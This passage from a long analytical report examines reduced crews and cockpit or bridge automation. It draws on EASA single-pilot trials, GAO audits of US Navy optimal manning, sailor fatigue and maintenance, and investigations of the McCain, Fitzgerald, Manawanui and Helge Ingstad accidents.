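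| Action | First officer awake for an hour (2 crews) | First officer just woken (3 crews) |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the engine to idle | 0.9 minutes | 0.5 minutes |
| Push the fire button | 0.9 minutes | 1.0 minutes |
| Release the first extinguisher | 1.0 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| Release the second extinguisher | 1.8 minutes | 2.0 minutes |
| Fire warning clears | 2.3 minutes | 6.1 minutes |

The crews carried out the urgent steps about equally fast. The last step, which Fischer and colleagues do not consider time-critical, took longer on average after an early waking, mainly because one crew needed 11 minutes. In one of the three crews, the first officer did not feel fit to act, so the captain did both jobs and checked his own work. Another captain slowed down to give his colleague time to wake up.

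This is only weak reassurance about sleep inertia. The first officers had woken from light sleep almost four minutes before the fire, and sleep inertia generally affects accuracy more than speed. The researchers planned for ten crews to fly both versions but recruited only five in ten months. Each crew flew one version, and the sample was too small for statistical tests.

In the second experiment, *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) examined workload and decisions. Nine crews flew two scenarios in an Airbus A350 simulator in September 2024. In one, a passenger fell ill, seemed to recover and then had a heart attack. In the other, one hydraulic system failed and then a second. The more senior pilot rested while the other flew. The resting pilots waited in a briefing room or coffee bar. They did not really sleep, and they knew that something would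 interrupt the flight.

To simulate sleep inertia, the researchers told the resting pilot not to touch the controls or take part in decisions for 15 minutes after being called back, though the pilot could watch and catch up. Five of the nine pilots broke this rule in the medical scenario, and six did in the hydraulic one. Several called the fixed wait artificial. An airline that relied on such a rule could expect pilots to break it in a real emergency too, when a groggy captain might overrule a colleague who was thinking clearly.

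While the flying pilot was alone or waiting for the other to recover, the median rating of mental demand was 3 out of 10 in the medical scenario and 7.9 in the hydraulic one. Two pilots gave the hydraulic failures a 10 and two gave them a 0. These figures may understate the work of flying alone, since many of the rested pilots had started helping early. The pilots also said the A350's automation made the failures much easier to handle than on an older aircraft. One pilot accidentally switched off the autopilot seconds after the first hydraulic failure and noticed only because this set off another warning.

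The medical scenario had no clear point at which to call the other pilot back. Four pilots called after the first or second message from the cabin, and five waited until a doctor asked for an immediate landing. Those who called early tended to have less work later. Several pilots said that junior colleagues might hesitate to wake a captain without a good reason, and that airlines could make this worse by planning flights that depended on uninterrupted rest.

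In 8 of the 18 runs, the flying pilot chose where to divert without waiting for the other pilot to return and recover. Niedermeier and Buch say that crews later corrected four of these choices, but their accounts of the individual scenarios describe only two reversals. In one, the pilot headed for Lisbon without noticing that strong crosswinds had closed the airport. The crew found the mistake when they reviewed the decision together, and went to Faro instead. This is direct evidence that a second pilot can catch an error, but the trial had no crews with two pilots on duty throughout, so it does not show how many more errors a lone pilot makes.

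### Why EASA could not accept the proposal

*Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Zon and Roelen, 2025) combines the experiments with interviews, a survey and earlier research. It examines what would replace the second pilot in each event that can occur in cruise.

The hardest task to replace is noticing that the flying pilot has become ill or fallen asleep. In an older simulation, a fellow pilot took an average of 90 seconds to notice subtle incapacitation. A colleague can see someone sweating or making illogical inputs, and can ask what is wrong. Cameras and eye trackers cannot yet detect the same range of problems reliably. A system that monitors control inputs may have nothing to detect during a quiet cruise, when the pilot might not touch anything for a long time. Cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes, but that interval is ten times the average detection time in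 the simulation, and some cargo flights have no cabin crew.

*Aeromedical Concerns About Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (2025) makes the same criticism of the sensors. It adds that data from today's long flights with extra pilots cannot predict how boredom or sleep inertia would affect this arrangement, because those flights keep two pilots at the controls.

*Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites American accident records showing 32 cases of pilot incapacitation on charter and similar flights from 1980 to 1989, which resulted in 32 deaths, all on single-pilot flights. Scheduled airlines had 51 cases in the same period, and each time the other pilot recovered the aircraft. The two groups flew different aircraft and routes, but the second pilot clearly made a difference in these cases. A sleeping colleague could still take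 over from a pilot who fell ill, if woken in time.

The solo period lasts two and a half hours, but a healthy pilot goes only a little over two hours between toilet breaks. If the cabin lost pressure at 35,000 feet, a sleeping pilot might have only 15 seconds to wake up, understand what had happened and put on an oxygen mask. The researchers found no adequate replacement for the checks that two pilots make on each other's work. Software could check some predictable tasks, but the pilot flying solo would have to check many decisions without help.

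EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, equivalent safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". This does not prove that the arrangement is dangerous. The experiments were small, and manufacturers had not given the researchers details of some planned equipment. But those who wanted to remove the second pilot had the burden of proof, and they had not met it. EASA now plans to focus on introducing new cockpit technology with two pilots on duty, and to consider smaller crews only if that technology proves effective.

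### Civil standards and wartime choices

EASA asked whether flying with one pilot was as safe as flying with two, but an air force under attack may have to choose between flying with one pilot and leaving the aircraft on the ground. Colonel Nate Vogel, commander of the 22nd Air Refueling Wing, gave this as a reason for the KC-46 flights, saying that a parked tanker is an easy target, while one in the air can move and keep working.

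Suppose 100 tankers are at a base when missiles are on the way. If the missiles would destroy a tenth of the aircraft on the ground, the base would lose ten tankers by leaving them there. If flying with one pilot causes one crash in every 1,000 sorties, it would lose an average of 0.1 tankers by launching them all. In this invented example, an arrangement that no airline could accept might still be safer in an attack. The number of people at risk also differs. According to Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, civil rules require two pilots on large aircraft partly because a crash could kill so many passengers, while single-pilot flying is common in the military.

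This reasoning does not cover the Air Force's wish to use smaller crews to keep tankers in the air longer, with people working at different times. The alternative may simply be to carry another pilot, and the European findings on fatigue and sleep inertia are relevant again. Freedom from civil rules also does not always lead to smaller crews, since the Air Force chose two pilots for the B-21.

### The optionally crewed Black Hawk

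On the KC-46 flights one pilot did the work of two, whereas in trials of a Black Hawk helicopter a computer has done the flying. Sikorsky, the Lockheed Martin company that builds the Black Hawk, has modified one to fly with two pilots, one or none. It first flew with nobody aboard in February 2022, at Fort Campbell in Kentucky. In 2024 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, hired Sikorsky to put the same automation on an experimental Army Black Hawk.

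In August 2025, during a National Guard exercise in Michigan, a soldier who was not a pilot used a tablet to plan and command the modified helicopter's missions, which included carrying cargo. The company says the soldier needed less than an hour of training. This suggests that the automation can do much of the skilled work of flying, so the operator mainly has to tell the helicopter where to go and what to do.

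The company was demonstrating its own product, though, and did not compare the helicopter with a conventional crew on the same missions. An exercise also has technicians nearby and less interference than a war. The demonstration is reasonable evidence that a Black Hawk can carry out planned tasks without a pilot's help, but it does not show how the helicopter would perform after an unexpected failure or how many people on the ground it would need in regular service.

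## What audits of the US Navy's smaller crews found

The US Navy has tried smaller crews on a far larger scale than any of these trials. Its optimal manning programme, which began in 2001, cut the crews of existing surface ships, and by 2009 the Navy's cruisers and destroyers carried about 16 percent fewer enlisted sailors. In 2010 the Navy concluded that the programme had made its ships less ready, and began to put people back. GAO has audited the Navy's crews several times since then, with years of records from working ships to draw on. But the Navy also changed its training, maintenance and deployments over the same period, so it is rarely possible to separate the effect of crew size in those records.

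### From two pilot ships to the surface fleet

According to GAO's *Military Readiness* (2010), the Navy first used the cruiser USS Mobile Bay and the destroyer USS Milius to find out whether different watches and better use of technology could reduce the work at sea without weakening the ships in combat. After analysts studied the jobs aboard, the Navy stopped posting lookouts on the port and starboard sides in typical conditions. It also merged watch stations, so that one sailor did what several had done. In 2004 it reduced the planned workload on all its cruisers and destroyers and told other surface ships to apply the lessons.

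The table gives the average number of enlisted sailors per ship. Officer numbers barely changed.

| Ship | Measure | 2001 | 2009 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruiser | Required | 383 | 301 | −21% |
| Cruiser | Funded | 345 | 295 | −14% |
| Cruiser | Assigned | 342 | 291 | −15% |
| Destroyer | Required | 324 | 259 | −20% |
| Destroyer | Funded | 292 | 251 | −14% |
| Destroyer | Assigned | 290 | 240 | −17% |

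The Navy lowered its crew requirement by more than the crews shrank, which made the ships look better staffed. In 2009 the average destroyer was 7 percent short of the new requirement and 26 percent short of the 2001 requirement. Which figure is fairer depends on how good the Navy's reasons were for the change.

### Less work and new assumptions

The Navy had tested the changes to watches on the pilot ships. New technology seems to have played a modest part, since GAO describes fewer lookouts and merged stations rather than new machines.

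The Navy had much weaker evidence for a second set of cuts. In February 2002 it changed the assumptions its planners use to calculate how many sailors a given workload requires. It lengthened the standard workweek from 67 to 70 hours, cut the allowance for fetching and putting away tools from 30 to 15 percent, and reduced a general allowance for lost productivity from 20 percent to between 2 and 8 percent.

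If a ship needs 1,000 hours of repairs a week, planners using a 20 percent productivity allowance count 1,200 hours, which takes 17.9 sailors working 67 hours each. With a 5 percent allowance, they count 1,050 hours, which takes 15 sailors working 70 hours each. The number of sailors required falls by 16 percent for the same repairs.

GAO found no evidence that the Navy had done the analysis its rules call for. Officials said they had changed the assumptions to lower the crew requirement to the number of positions the Navy was funding, because ships had always sailed with fewer people than required. They also cited a 2001 CNA study of the workweek, but it covered one ship, and CNA had warned against using it to lengthen the workweek on others. The Navy's auditors criticised the changes in 2005. The Navy replied that it had requested money for a proper study, but by April 2010 GAO had found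 no evidence that anyone had done it.

GAO reports only the combined effect of the new watches and the new assumptions, but the officials' explanation allows a rough estimate of each. In 2001 the average destroyer's requirement was 32 positions above its funded level. If the new assumptions closed exactly that gap, they account for 32 of the 65 positions cut from the destroyer requirement. The same calculation for cruisers gives 38 of 82, which is also nearly half.

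The officials were right that a destroyer could sail with 290 enlisted sailors, since destroyers had done so for years. But this is no evidence that those sailors finished the maintenance or slept enough, and the Navy then cut the crew to 240.

The planners also counted only the work at sea, because they assumed that ships have less to do in port. Sailors on the 11 ships GAO visited disagreed. In port, they had to guard the ship under stricter antiterrorism rules and do repairs that shrinking workshops ashore no longer did. They also had fewer people available, because sailors take leave and attend courses in port, and some go to help other ships.

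### The condition of the ships by 2009

Many sailors told GAO that the smaller crews were harming their ships. They said they could no longer prepare for a major inspection without borrowing people. Sailors on destroyers said they could now run only one resupply station at a time at sea, instead of two, so they had to sail alongside the supply ship for longer, which is dangerous.

Inspection records give some support to these complaints. Inspectors judged 1 of 59 cruisers and destroyers unfit for sustained combat from 2003 to 2007, and 6 of 26 in 2008 and 2009. GAO considered the numbers too small to establish a trend. If the failure rate had stayed the same, six or more of the seven failures would fall in the last two years only about 3 times in 1,000, so the rate had probably risen. This calculation somewhat overstates the evidence, because the years were grouped after the results were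 known. Stricter inspectors or older ships could also explain the increase. The borrowed sailors, however, may have hidden some of the deterioration.

The accident records are less informative, because GAO found no trend in them and did not examine the circumstances of each accident. In 2001, the two types of ship had 1 accident that badly injured someone or did at least $200,000 of damage. They had 7 in 2006, 3 in 2007 and 7 in 2009.

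In 2003 the Navy also replaced a six-month classroom course for new officers with computer discs that they worked through aboard ship, which saved about $50 million a year. Ships' leaders said that people trained by computer needed more teaching when they arrived, and that smaller crews had fewer people to teach them. However, in the only test of the computer training, engineering students on the new course remembered more than those on the old one. The Navy ran that test once and did not follow the students to their ships. If crews were struggling by 2009, the training, the crew cuts or both could have been responsible.

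### The comparison of costs

GAO's *Right-Sizing Navy Ship Crews* (2017) compared personnel and maintenance costs for each class of ship from the start of optimal manning to 2015. Personnel costs fell for most classes, even though the Navy had restored some of the positions by then. But maintenance costs rose by tens of millions of dollars, enough to cancel the savings, and the maintenance backlog also grew.

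The auditors did not isolate the effect of crew size. Navy officials blamed the smaller crews, longer deployments and other factors. GAO told the Senate in September 2017 that the fleet had shrunk from 333 ships in 1998 to 277, but about 100 were still deployed overseas at any time. The share of the fleet deployed had therefore risen from 30 to 36 percent, leaving less time for repairs. CNA lists several other changes to crews in the same period, including moving pay and personnel clerks ashore and lending sailors to other units.

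Costs and backlogs continued to rise for most ship classes after optimal manning ended. This suggests that crew size was not the only cause, but the evidence is not very strong because the Navy reversed only part of its crew cuts and neglected maintenance can take years to cause a breakdown.

Differences between home ports also suggest causes other than optimal manning. From 2009 to 2014, daily reports of broken or degraded equipment rose by 69 percent on ships based in the United States and by 116 percent on ships based overseas. Optimal manning covered surface ships in both places, so it probably does not explain the difference. Schedules might explain it, since the Navy planned to keep cruisers and destroyers based in Japan deployed 67 percent of the time and set aside no time for training.

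Some of the extra maintenance cost may also come from contractors doing repairs that sailors used to do. This shift lowers the Navy's personnel costs and raises its maintenance costs, even if the ship's condition stays the same. It would not explain the growing backlog, however.

In the September testimony, after two fatal collisions, GAO was firmer about the cause, saying that the ships' condition had declined with fewer sailors aboard and that this had contributed to costs that outweighed any savings. In GAO's *The Size and Composition of Navy Ship Crews* (2017), John Pendleton, who led the work, called the programme an illustration of the "no-such-thing-as-a-free-lunch adage". But the testimony relied on the same cost analysis as the audit, so the earlier caution still applies. The Navy did not get the overall saving it wanted. Smaller crews probably added to the cost of upkeep, but nobody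 has established by how much.

### The larger destroyer crew

An internal Navy study in 2014 found that sailors worked about 90 hours a week, compared with the 70 that planners assumed. Training and administrative duties brought their time on duty to 108 hours, compared with a planned 81. That left 60 hours a week. If meals and personal needs took the 28 hours that planners allow, sailors had 32 hours for sleep, or about four and a half hours a night.

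After GAO's 2017 audit, the Navy measured workloads across the fleet, and in January 2019 it changed its rules for setting crew sizes. Planners now have to count work in port, allow time for individual training and review their assumptions when conditions change. The new calculations added 32 people to the required crew of an Arleigh Burke destroyer, an increase of about 10 percent. They added 27 for a cruiser and 23 for a San Antonio amphibious ship.

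The Navy added sailors more slowly than it raised crew requirements. GAO reported in 2021 that the Navy can take two to three years to authorise new positions, and then needs recruits to fill them. In August 2020 the average destroyer had 85 percent of the enlisted sailors it required, a shortage of 48. These figures imply a requirement of roughly 320 and a crew of roughly 272. The requirement was back to about its 2001 level, but the crew was still about 18 people smaller than in 2001.

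Much of the shortage came from the 32 positions added to the requirement. Without them, the same crew would have been only about 16 people short. Part of the fleet's growing gap between required and actual crews therefore came from the Navy's more realistic count of the work, not from shrinking crews.

### Why crews grew on the newest ships

Crews also grew on ships that the Navy had designed for few people. By commonly cited figures, the Navy planned a core crew of 40 for the Littoral Combat Ship and added about 10 people in 2013. After a 2016 review, it merged the core crew with the specialists who operated the mission equipment, for a total of about 70, excluding the helicopter detachment. Some of this last increase came only from counting the crew differently, because many of those specialists had already been sailing with the ship.

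The Zumwalt's crew also grew beyond the planned 147. The Navy now lists 197, though aviators may not be counted the same way in both figures.

The Navy kept the Littoral Combat Ship's crew small by giving much of the maintenance to contractors ashore. This is hardest to do on a long deployment. American law generally bars the Navy from using foreign shipyards to maintain ships based in the United States, except to fix battle damage or make repairs needed to continue a voyage. If something else breaks far from home, the Navy has to fly people out, put off the repair or leave it to the crew.

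A very small crew has little time to deal with such surprises. Suppose 40 sailors each work 70 hours a week, for a total of 2,800 hours. Staffing ten posts around the clock takes 1,680 of those hours and leaves 1,120 for everything else. Ten more sailors would add 700 hours, so a crew larger by a quarter would have over 60 percent more time for other work. If a navy has underestimated the work on such a ship, adding a few people can therefore help a lot.

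The designers also expected each sailor to do several jobs. This saves positions, but a replacement takes longer to train, and one sick sailor leaves several jobs undone. A sailor can also be needed for two jobs at once. Sailors on a conventional amphibious ship told GAO that rescue swimmers aboard were sometimes unavailable for maintenance because their rescue duties came first. On a Littoral Combat Ship, many more of the crew have a second job that can take them away from their first.

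On the Zumwalt, the Navy was relying on new automation and help from shore. GAO's *Navy Shipbuilding* attributes the Navy's optimistic estimates of the ship's operating and support costs to unproven assumptions. The crew may have grown because the automation did less than its designers hoped or because they overlooked some of the work, but the crew totals do not show which.

Even with the extra people, both classes have far smaller crews than older ships of similar size. The growth of their crews is evidence that the Navy's plans were too optimistic, but not that designing a ship for a small crew is a mistake. A ship designed for few people has machinery, firefighting systems and support ashore chosen to suit a small crew. A destroyer with 272 of its 320 enlisted sailors has the equipment and watches of a ship designed for a larger crew, so the people aboard have to do the missing sailors'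 work or leave it undone. Under optimal manning, the Navy lowered the required crew on ships it had built for more people, so a destroyer could look almost fully crewed without having much new equipment to reduce the work.

### How much officers slept

In 2020, GAO surveyed a random sample of the officers who run surface ships. It received 351 usable answers, a response rate of 41 percent. It based its estimates on the 143 respondents who had been at sea in the previous year and had stood watch in charge of the bridge, combat systems or engines.

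Only 14 percent of the officers surveyed had slept the recommended seven hours or more a day on their latest deployment, and 67 percent had slept five hours or less. Eighty-eight percent said their ship did not keep workdays within the recommended 12 hours. The margin of error is up to 10 percentage points, so the share sleeping five hours or less could be as low as 57 percent. The response rate is a bigger concern, because exhausted officers may have been more eager to respond or too busy to do so.

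The Navy's own survey that year gave similar results. It drew more than 10,000 responses from officers and enlisted sailors, who slept an average of 5.4 hours a day. The respondents were not a representative sample, but the similarity between the two sets of results makes it less likely that GAO happened to hear from an unusually tired group.

In the Navy's survey, the main obstacles to sleep were workload, required meetings and drills. Bad watch schedules were probably a smaller cause, since nearly 90 percent of the people in GAO's survey worked schedules designed to fit the body's 24-hour rhythm. The most common schedule was three hours on watch and nine off, or six hours of watch a day. Officers on this schedule still worked long days, so the extra hours must have come mostly from other duties. The schedule also requires four people per post instead of three, so a ship can use it only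 if it has enough qualified people.

Most of the officers GAO surveyed considered crew shortages a barrier to managing fatigue, and 84 percent said that fatigue sometimes or often affected their ship's operations. These opinions come from direct experience and are good evidence that officers were short of sleep. They are much weaker evidence that crew cuts caused it, because GAO did not compare fatigue on well-crewed and poorly crewed ships, and it surveyed only officers, whose numbers had barely changed under optimal manning.

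In 2017 the Navy introduced a fatigue policy with a minimum of seven hours of sleep, a maximum shift of eight hours and a maximum workday of 12 hours, but it mostly asked captains to consider these limits. In December 2020 the Navy told captains to follow its guidelines, raised the minimum to seven and a half hours of sleep and dropped the limit on shifts. GAO carried out its survey before these changes, so the answers cannot show whether the stricter policy works.

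### Repairs at sea

For its 2024 audit of maintenance by sailors, GAO surveyed the executive officers, or seconds-in-command, of 232 ships and submarines. Ninety-one percent responded, a much higher rate than in the fatigue survey. Auditors also visited 25 vessels, where they interviewed more than 140 leaders and talked with more than 200 sailors.

Sixty-three percent of the executive officers said repairs at sea were moderately to extremely difficult with the sailors assigned, and about 43 percent said the same of routine maintenance at sea. Seventy-five percent said sailors found it at least moderately difficult to complete repairs with the classroom training available. A larger crew might therefore not solve the problem if the additional sailors did not know how to do the work.

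Sailors assigned to a ship may also be away from it. On one day in port in October 2023, about 83 percent of the sailors assigned to the aircraft carrier USS George H. W. Bush reported for duty. On one submarine, the division that looks after ventilation, refrigeration and other equipment had 18 funded positions, but only 12 sailors reported for duty. Three of them were on loan from other vessels, so the submarine's own crew filled only half of the positions.

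Engineering departments do some of the heaviest maintenance aboard, but on 19 of the 25 vessels, sailors in those departments matched the rank and skills of their positions less well than the crew did on average. GAO did not choose the vessels at random, so the pattern may not hold across the fleet.

The total backlog of maintenance jobs for sailors fell during fiscal 2023, though it rose on submarines. Jobs serious enough to limit a ship's missions made up only about 3 percent of the backlog, but their number rose by about 8 percent. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy's Manning Shortage is Hurting Underway Maintenance* puts the number of these serious jobs at about 9,000 by the end of the year. These figures are counts of jobs, not hours, so the backlog could shrink while the remaining work grew if sailors finished many small jobs and put off a few large ones.

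### Crew shortages and reforms since 2023

In November 2023, the Navy had 70,705 enlisted sailors aboard aircraft carriers, surface ships and attack submarines that required 84,379, a shortage of 16 percent. These figures exclude Littoral Combat Ships and Zumwalt-class destroyers, so the shortage is on ships with conventional crews. Two months later, the whole Navy was nearly 25,000 enlisted sailors below its target, and almost 47,000 of its 277,000 enlisted sailors had some restriction on deploying.

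In a separate 2024 audit, GAO found that the Navy counted some junior sailors as filling positions that required more senior ones, so the shortage of experienced sailors may be worse than the Navy calculated.

By January 2026, GAO had closed four of the eight recommendations from its 2021 audit because the Navy had acted on them. The Navy now compares its crews with the required number of sailors, reviews its crewing targets every year and requires ships to collect data on fatigue. It has also calculated that it would need 3,000 to 10,000 more people over the next 30 years to fill all required positions than to fill only the funded ones. However, in September 2024 the Navy had still not required anyone to document the reasons for changing a crewing target, according to Baird Maritime's *Report shows US Navy faces persistent challenges in surface ship maintenance*.

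GAO considers three other recommendations partly addressed. The Navy has tested devices that record sailors' sleep and software that uses the data to plan watches, but has not set aside money to expand the tests. It expects to have a plan by September 2027 for funding a fatigue system. It also has to count the extra work that its new training programme will give sailors aboard ship, and do more to help ships that do not follow the fatigue policy.

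The recommendation that remains fully open is to address the causes of fatigue. A Navy survey in fiscal 2022 found that the two leading causes were workload and uncomfortable mattresses. The Navy has extended its rest policy to aircraft carrier crews, is trying to reduce paperwork, and expects to finish developing a better mattress by September 2028. GAO will not close the recommendation until the Navy has replaced the mattresses and addressed the shortage of sailors. All seven recommendations from the 2024 maintenance audit also remain open, including one to track how many assigned sailors are available for duty.

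## What accident investigations say about small crews and automation

Accident reports are good evidence of how automation confuses people, but weaker evidence about crew size, because nobody can rerun an accident with more people aboard. Investigators study one ship at a time and can often work out, to the second, who used which control, whereas an audit can cover hundreds of ships but can seldom explain a particular accident. In most of the cases below, investigators blamed training, procedures or equipment design. The clearest official criticism of how a navy crewed its ships comes from Norway and concerns inexperience and vacancies more than crew size.

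### How USS John S. McCain lost track of its steering

On 21 August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with the tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait, killing ten of the roughly 300 sailors on the destroyer. The US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*, the most detailed account, found that the steering had worked throughout. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found the same. The crew thought the steering had failed because control had moved from one console to another without their noticing.

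A year earlier, technicians had replaced the ship's traditional steering controls with touch screens. The new system was meant to save money by letting fewer sailors steer the ship safely, according to a ProPublica investigation republished by gCaptain. The helmsman steers, and the lee helmsman, in the next seat, controls the speed of the two propellers. The touch screens let one sailor do both jobs, and one was doing both as the ship entered the strait. At 4:36 that morning the captain had put the steering into backup manual mode, which let another station take over the steering without the helmsman's agreement.

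| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:19 | The captain sees the helmsman struggling to steer and adjust speed together, and orders the lee helmsman to take the throttles |
| 5:20:39 | Control of the steering moves to the lee helm by mistake, and the rudder returns to the centre |
| 5:20:47 | The lee helm takes control of the left propeller |
| 5:21 | The helmsman reports that he has lost steering |
| 5:22:04 | The lee helm takes control of the right propeller |
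| 5:22:05 | The captain orders the ship to slow to 10 knots, but the lee helmsman slows only the left propeller |
| 5:22:45 | The second-in-command notices that the ship is slowing too little, and the captain orders 5 knots |
| 5:23:01 | A sailor at the backup steering station in the stern takes control |
| 5:23:16 | The helmsman takes the steering back |
| 5:23:24 | The lee helmsman finally matches the two propellers |
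| 5:23:27 | The stern station takes control again |
| 5:23:58 | The ships collide |

The helmsman had been holding the rudder one to four degrees to the right to offset a current. When the rudder centred, the ship began to drift left, towards the Alnic. The lee helmsman had not linked the two throttles, so when the order came to slow down, only the left propeller slowed at first. The right one stayed at its setting for 20 knots for more than a minute longer, which made the ship turn left more than twice as fast. Then the sailor in the stern took control without checking the rudder order on the console there, which was 33 degrees left.

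The bridge team responded to the failure they thought they had by switching to spare steering units, sending people to the stern and changing the ship's lights to warn others that it could not manoeuvre. Pressing an override button on the console would have given them back the steering and, the NTSB thought, would probably have prevented the collision. They had about three minutes, compared with 20 or 60 seconds in the handover experiment with simulated ships, but the extra time helped little because they had misunderstood the problem.

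The US Navy traced the confusion to poor training. Several of the sailors who controlled the steering were on loan from the cruiser USS Antietam, whose controls were significantly different. The senior officer responsible for training standards did not understand how to transfer steering between consoles. Sailors could qualify for the watch without demonstrating a transfer, according to Soule's summary of the NTSB report, and the written procedures on the bridge did not describe one. ProPublica's *How We Reconstructed the Flawed Navigation Controls* reports that the system's documentation also omitted the button that linked the throttles, and that the consoles and software varied from ship to ship. It remains unclear who transferred the steering. The lee helmsman and his supervisor both said they had been trying to transfer the throttles.

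The NTSB also found that the touch-screen design made the crew's errors more likely, one of its 27 findings reprinted in the boating magazine PassageMaker. However, its report, *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*, identifies the probable cause as the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures.

The NTSB did not blame the number of people aboard the destroyer in any of its 27 findings. The captain, his second-in-command and several other officers were on the bridge, and the trouble began when the captain split one sailor's job between two sailors. The only finding about crew numbers concerns the tanker, which had fewer people on its bridge than its company's rules required. The NTSB thought that more people would probably not have changed the outcome.

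The US Navy did criticise how the captain used the people he had. A destroyer posts a larger bridge team with specialised qualifications when it enters port. The captain planned to post this team at 6:00, after the ship had entered the busiest water, although three senior officers had recommended posting it earlier. The Navy concluded that a collision would have been unlikely with the team in place.

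Crew size may still have mattered indirectly. The NTSB found that the bridge team, particularly the lee helmsman, was acutely fatigued. A shortage of sailors can lead to long hours and to borrowing people from other ships, but the NTSB did not attribute the fatigue or the borrowed sailors to a shortage.

### The return to physical throttles

After the 2017 collisions, NAVSEA surveyed sailors about their bridge controls. The sailors most often asked for physical throttles, according to USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019). The Navy decided to install them on all Arleigh Burke destroyers that had the touch-screen system. Rear Admiral Bill Galinis, who was in charge of ship programmes, said the Navy had made the controls "just overly complex". He also said no Navy specification covered bridge design, which left much of it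 to shipbuilders.

Two levers side by side let a sailor see and feel whether the propellers are at the same setting, according to the NTSB report quoted by Task & Purpose. This addresses one of the errors on the McCain, but a speed lever alone would probably not have prevented the first error, when steering moved to the lee helm before anyone slowed a propeller. The Navy also planned to keep the touch screens and add the throttles to them.

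The survey is good evidence of what sailors wanted, but a simulator test that counted errors with each design would be better evidence of which is safer. The older controls may also take more sailors to operate. In Marketplace's *For US Navy destroyers, old controls might be safer than new tech* (2019), a reporter who covered the decision said that touch screens are useful on ships with smaller crews because they put so many controls within one person's reach.

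About 60 destroyers were due to get the throttles, starting in the summer of 2020, but progress was slow. In May 2023, sailors from USS Fitzgerald were still practising on land with a new bridge system that their ship would not have until the following year (Sullivan 2023, *NSWCPD Hosts Steering and Propulsion Control System Physical Throttle Training Summit*). The Navy has since begun to replace the steering software as well. *First Group of DDG-51 Arleigh Burke-class Guided-Missile Destroyer Sailors* (Ell 2025) describes the first destroyer crew to train on a common version, which engineers originally developed for aircraft carriers. Common software should reduce the differences between ships that confused the sailors on loan to the McCain.

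### USS Fitzgerald, a collision without a control problem

Two months before the McCain's accident, the destroyer USS Fitzgerald collided with the container ship ACX Crystal off Japan, and seven sailors died. According to the US Navy's account, nobody had trouble with the steering or throttles. The officer in charge of the bridge mistook the Crystal for another ship that would pass farther away. The Fitzgerald kept its course and speed of 20 knots until about a minute before the collision, and the officer never called the captain.

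The Fitzgerald also had about 300 sailors. Teams were on watch on the bridge and in the combat information centre, where sailors track nearby vessels, but neither gave the officer the information needed to correct the mistake. The ship had a collision much like the McCain's even though its crew was large and understood the controls. Two accidents are too few to show whether the touch screens raised the overall risk.

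### The autopilot on HMNZS Manawanui

The McCain's crew experienced what researchers call mode confusion. They thought a machine was in one state when it was in another, and they mistook its normal behaviour for a fault. The same thing happened seven years later on a New Zealand ship with much simpler automation.

On 5 October 2024 the survey and diving ship HMNZS Manawanui was mapping the seabed near a reef off Samoa. The crew tried to turn away from land, but the ship held its course. They concluded that its thrusters, which are steerable propellers, had failed. A naval court of inquiry found that the thrusters were working and that the crew had left the autopilot on. The ship hit the reef, caught fire and sank. All 75 people aboard survived.

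The autopilot kept the ship on a heading, as designed. The crew could have regained control by checking one panel and switching to manual steering, much as the McCain's crew could have pressed the override button. The court's main criticisms concerned training, experience, planning and failure to follow procedures, and it did not attribute the grounding to having too few people aboard. More people on the bridge would have helped only if one of them had thought to check the autopilot.

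### The frigate Helge Ingstad

Early on 8 November 2018 the Norwegian frigate Helge Ingstad was sailing down a fjord when it collided with the tanker Sola TS, which had just left an oil terminal. All 137 people on the frigate survived, seven with minor injuries, but the ship sank.

The frigate Helge Ingstad had seven people on its bridge, according to The Maritime Executive's *Helge Ingstad Collision* (2019). The tanker it collided with had four, including the pilot, according to USNI News' *Report on 2018 Collision of Norwegian Warship Helge Ingstad* (2019). The frigate's larger team mistook the tanker for a stationary object on land. Some of the seven were taking up the others' attention, because the team was training people for two of the watch posts while sailing at 17 to 18 knots. Investigators found that this left the team less able to follow the traffic around it. The officer of the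 watch also had to instruct, with little experience of doing so, according to Defense News' *Safety report slams the Norwegian Navy for training, safety shortfalls* (2019).

The frigate also received signals from the automatic identification system, which ships use to broadcast their names and positions, but did not transmit its own. Although the system worked, the tanker and the traffic control centre on land could not immediately identify the approaching frigate because they relied heavily on those signals.

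*Part two report on the collision between the frigate HNoMS 'Helge Ingstad'* (2021), by the Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority (NSIA), covers what happened next. The tanker tore open 46 metres of the frigate's side, cut cables and pipes, and set off many alarms at once. The bridge team believed they could control neither the steering nor the engines, and they could not reach the engineers who might have helped. About ten minutes later the frigate ran aground. NSIA thought the crew could most likely have prevented the grounding by applying the ship's emergency procedures.

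The crew then tried to pump out the water, but never got the pumping system to work effectively. Even if they had, the flooding would eventually have overwhelmed it. According to stability calculations, they could have saved the frigate by closing its doors and hatches before they left. Early reports, such as Navy Times' *Early report blames confused watchstanders, possible design flaws for Norway's sunken frigate* (2018), focused on water spreading through the hollow propeller shafts. The final investigation found that the ship would have sunk even without that flooding, because the doors were open.

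The Norwegian Navy had three levels of closure for doors, hatches and valves. Under its damage-control handbook, the crew should have closed everything when the general alarm sounded. In practice, frigate crews, like those in several other NATO navies, left many doors open at first so that they could move equipment to the damaged area. This time the crew never closed them. An inspection in 2016 had found the same failure in an exercise.

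The frigate's control system had settings that could arrange the pumps and power supply for each of the three levels. These settings might have helped, but the crew seldom used them in drills and did not use them that morning. The navy had also changed the plan for marking doors without updating the system, so the system did not match the ship.

The designers had automated the frigate heavily so that it could sail with as few people as possible. If one system failed, another was supposed to start. The navy also used what it called a lean manning concept, mainly to reduce operating costs. A small crew had to consist of experienced people who could each do several jobs and who had trained together for a long time. NSIA found that the crew did not meet these conditions:

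- The navy had replaced about 37 percent of the crew, or roughly 50 people, since a major inspection in March 2018.
- The officer in charge of engineering was filling in for someone on leave, and a more junior engineer had moved up to take his previous post. The officer who led damage control had also started that job in the autumn.
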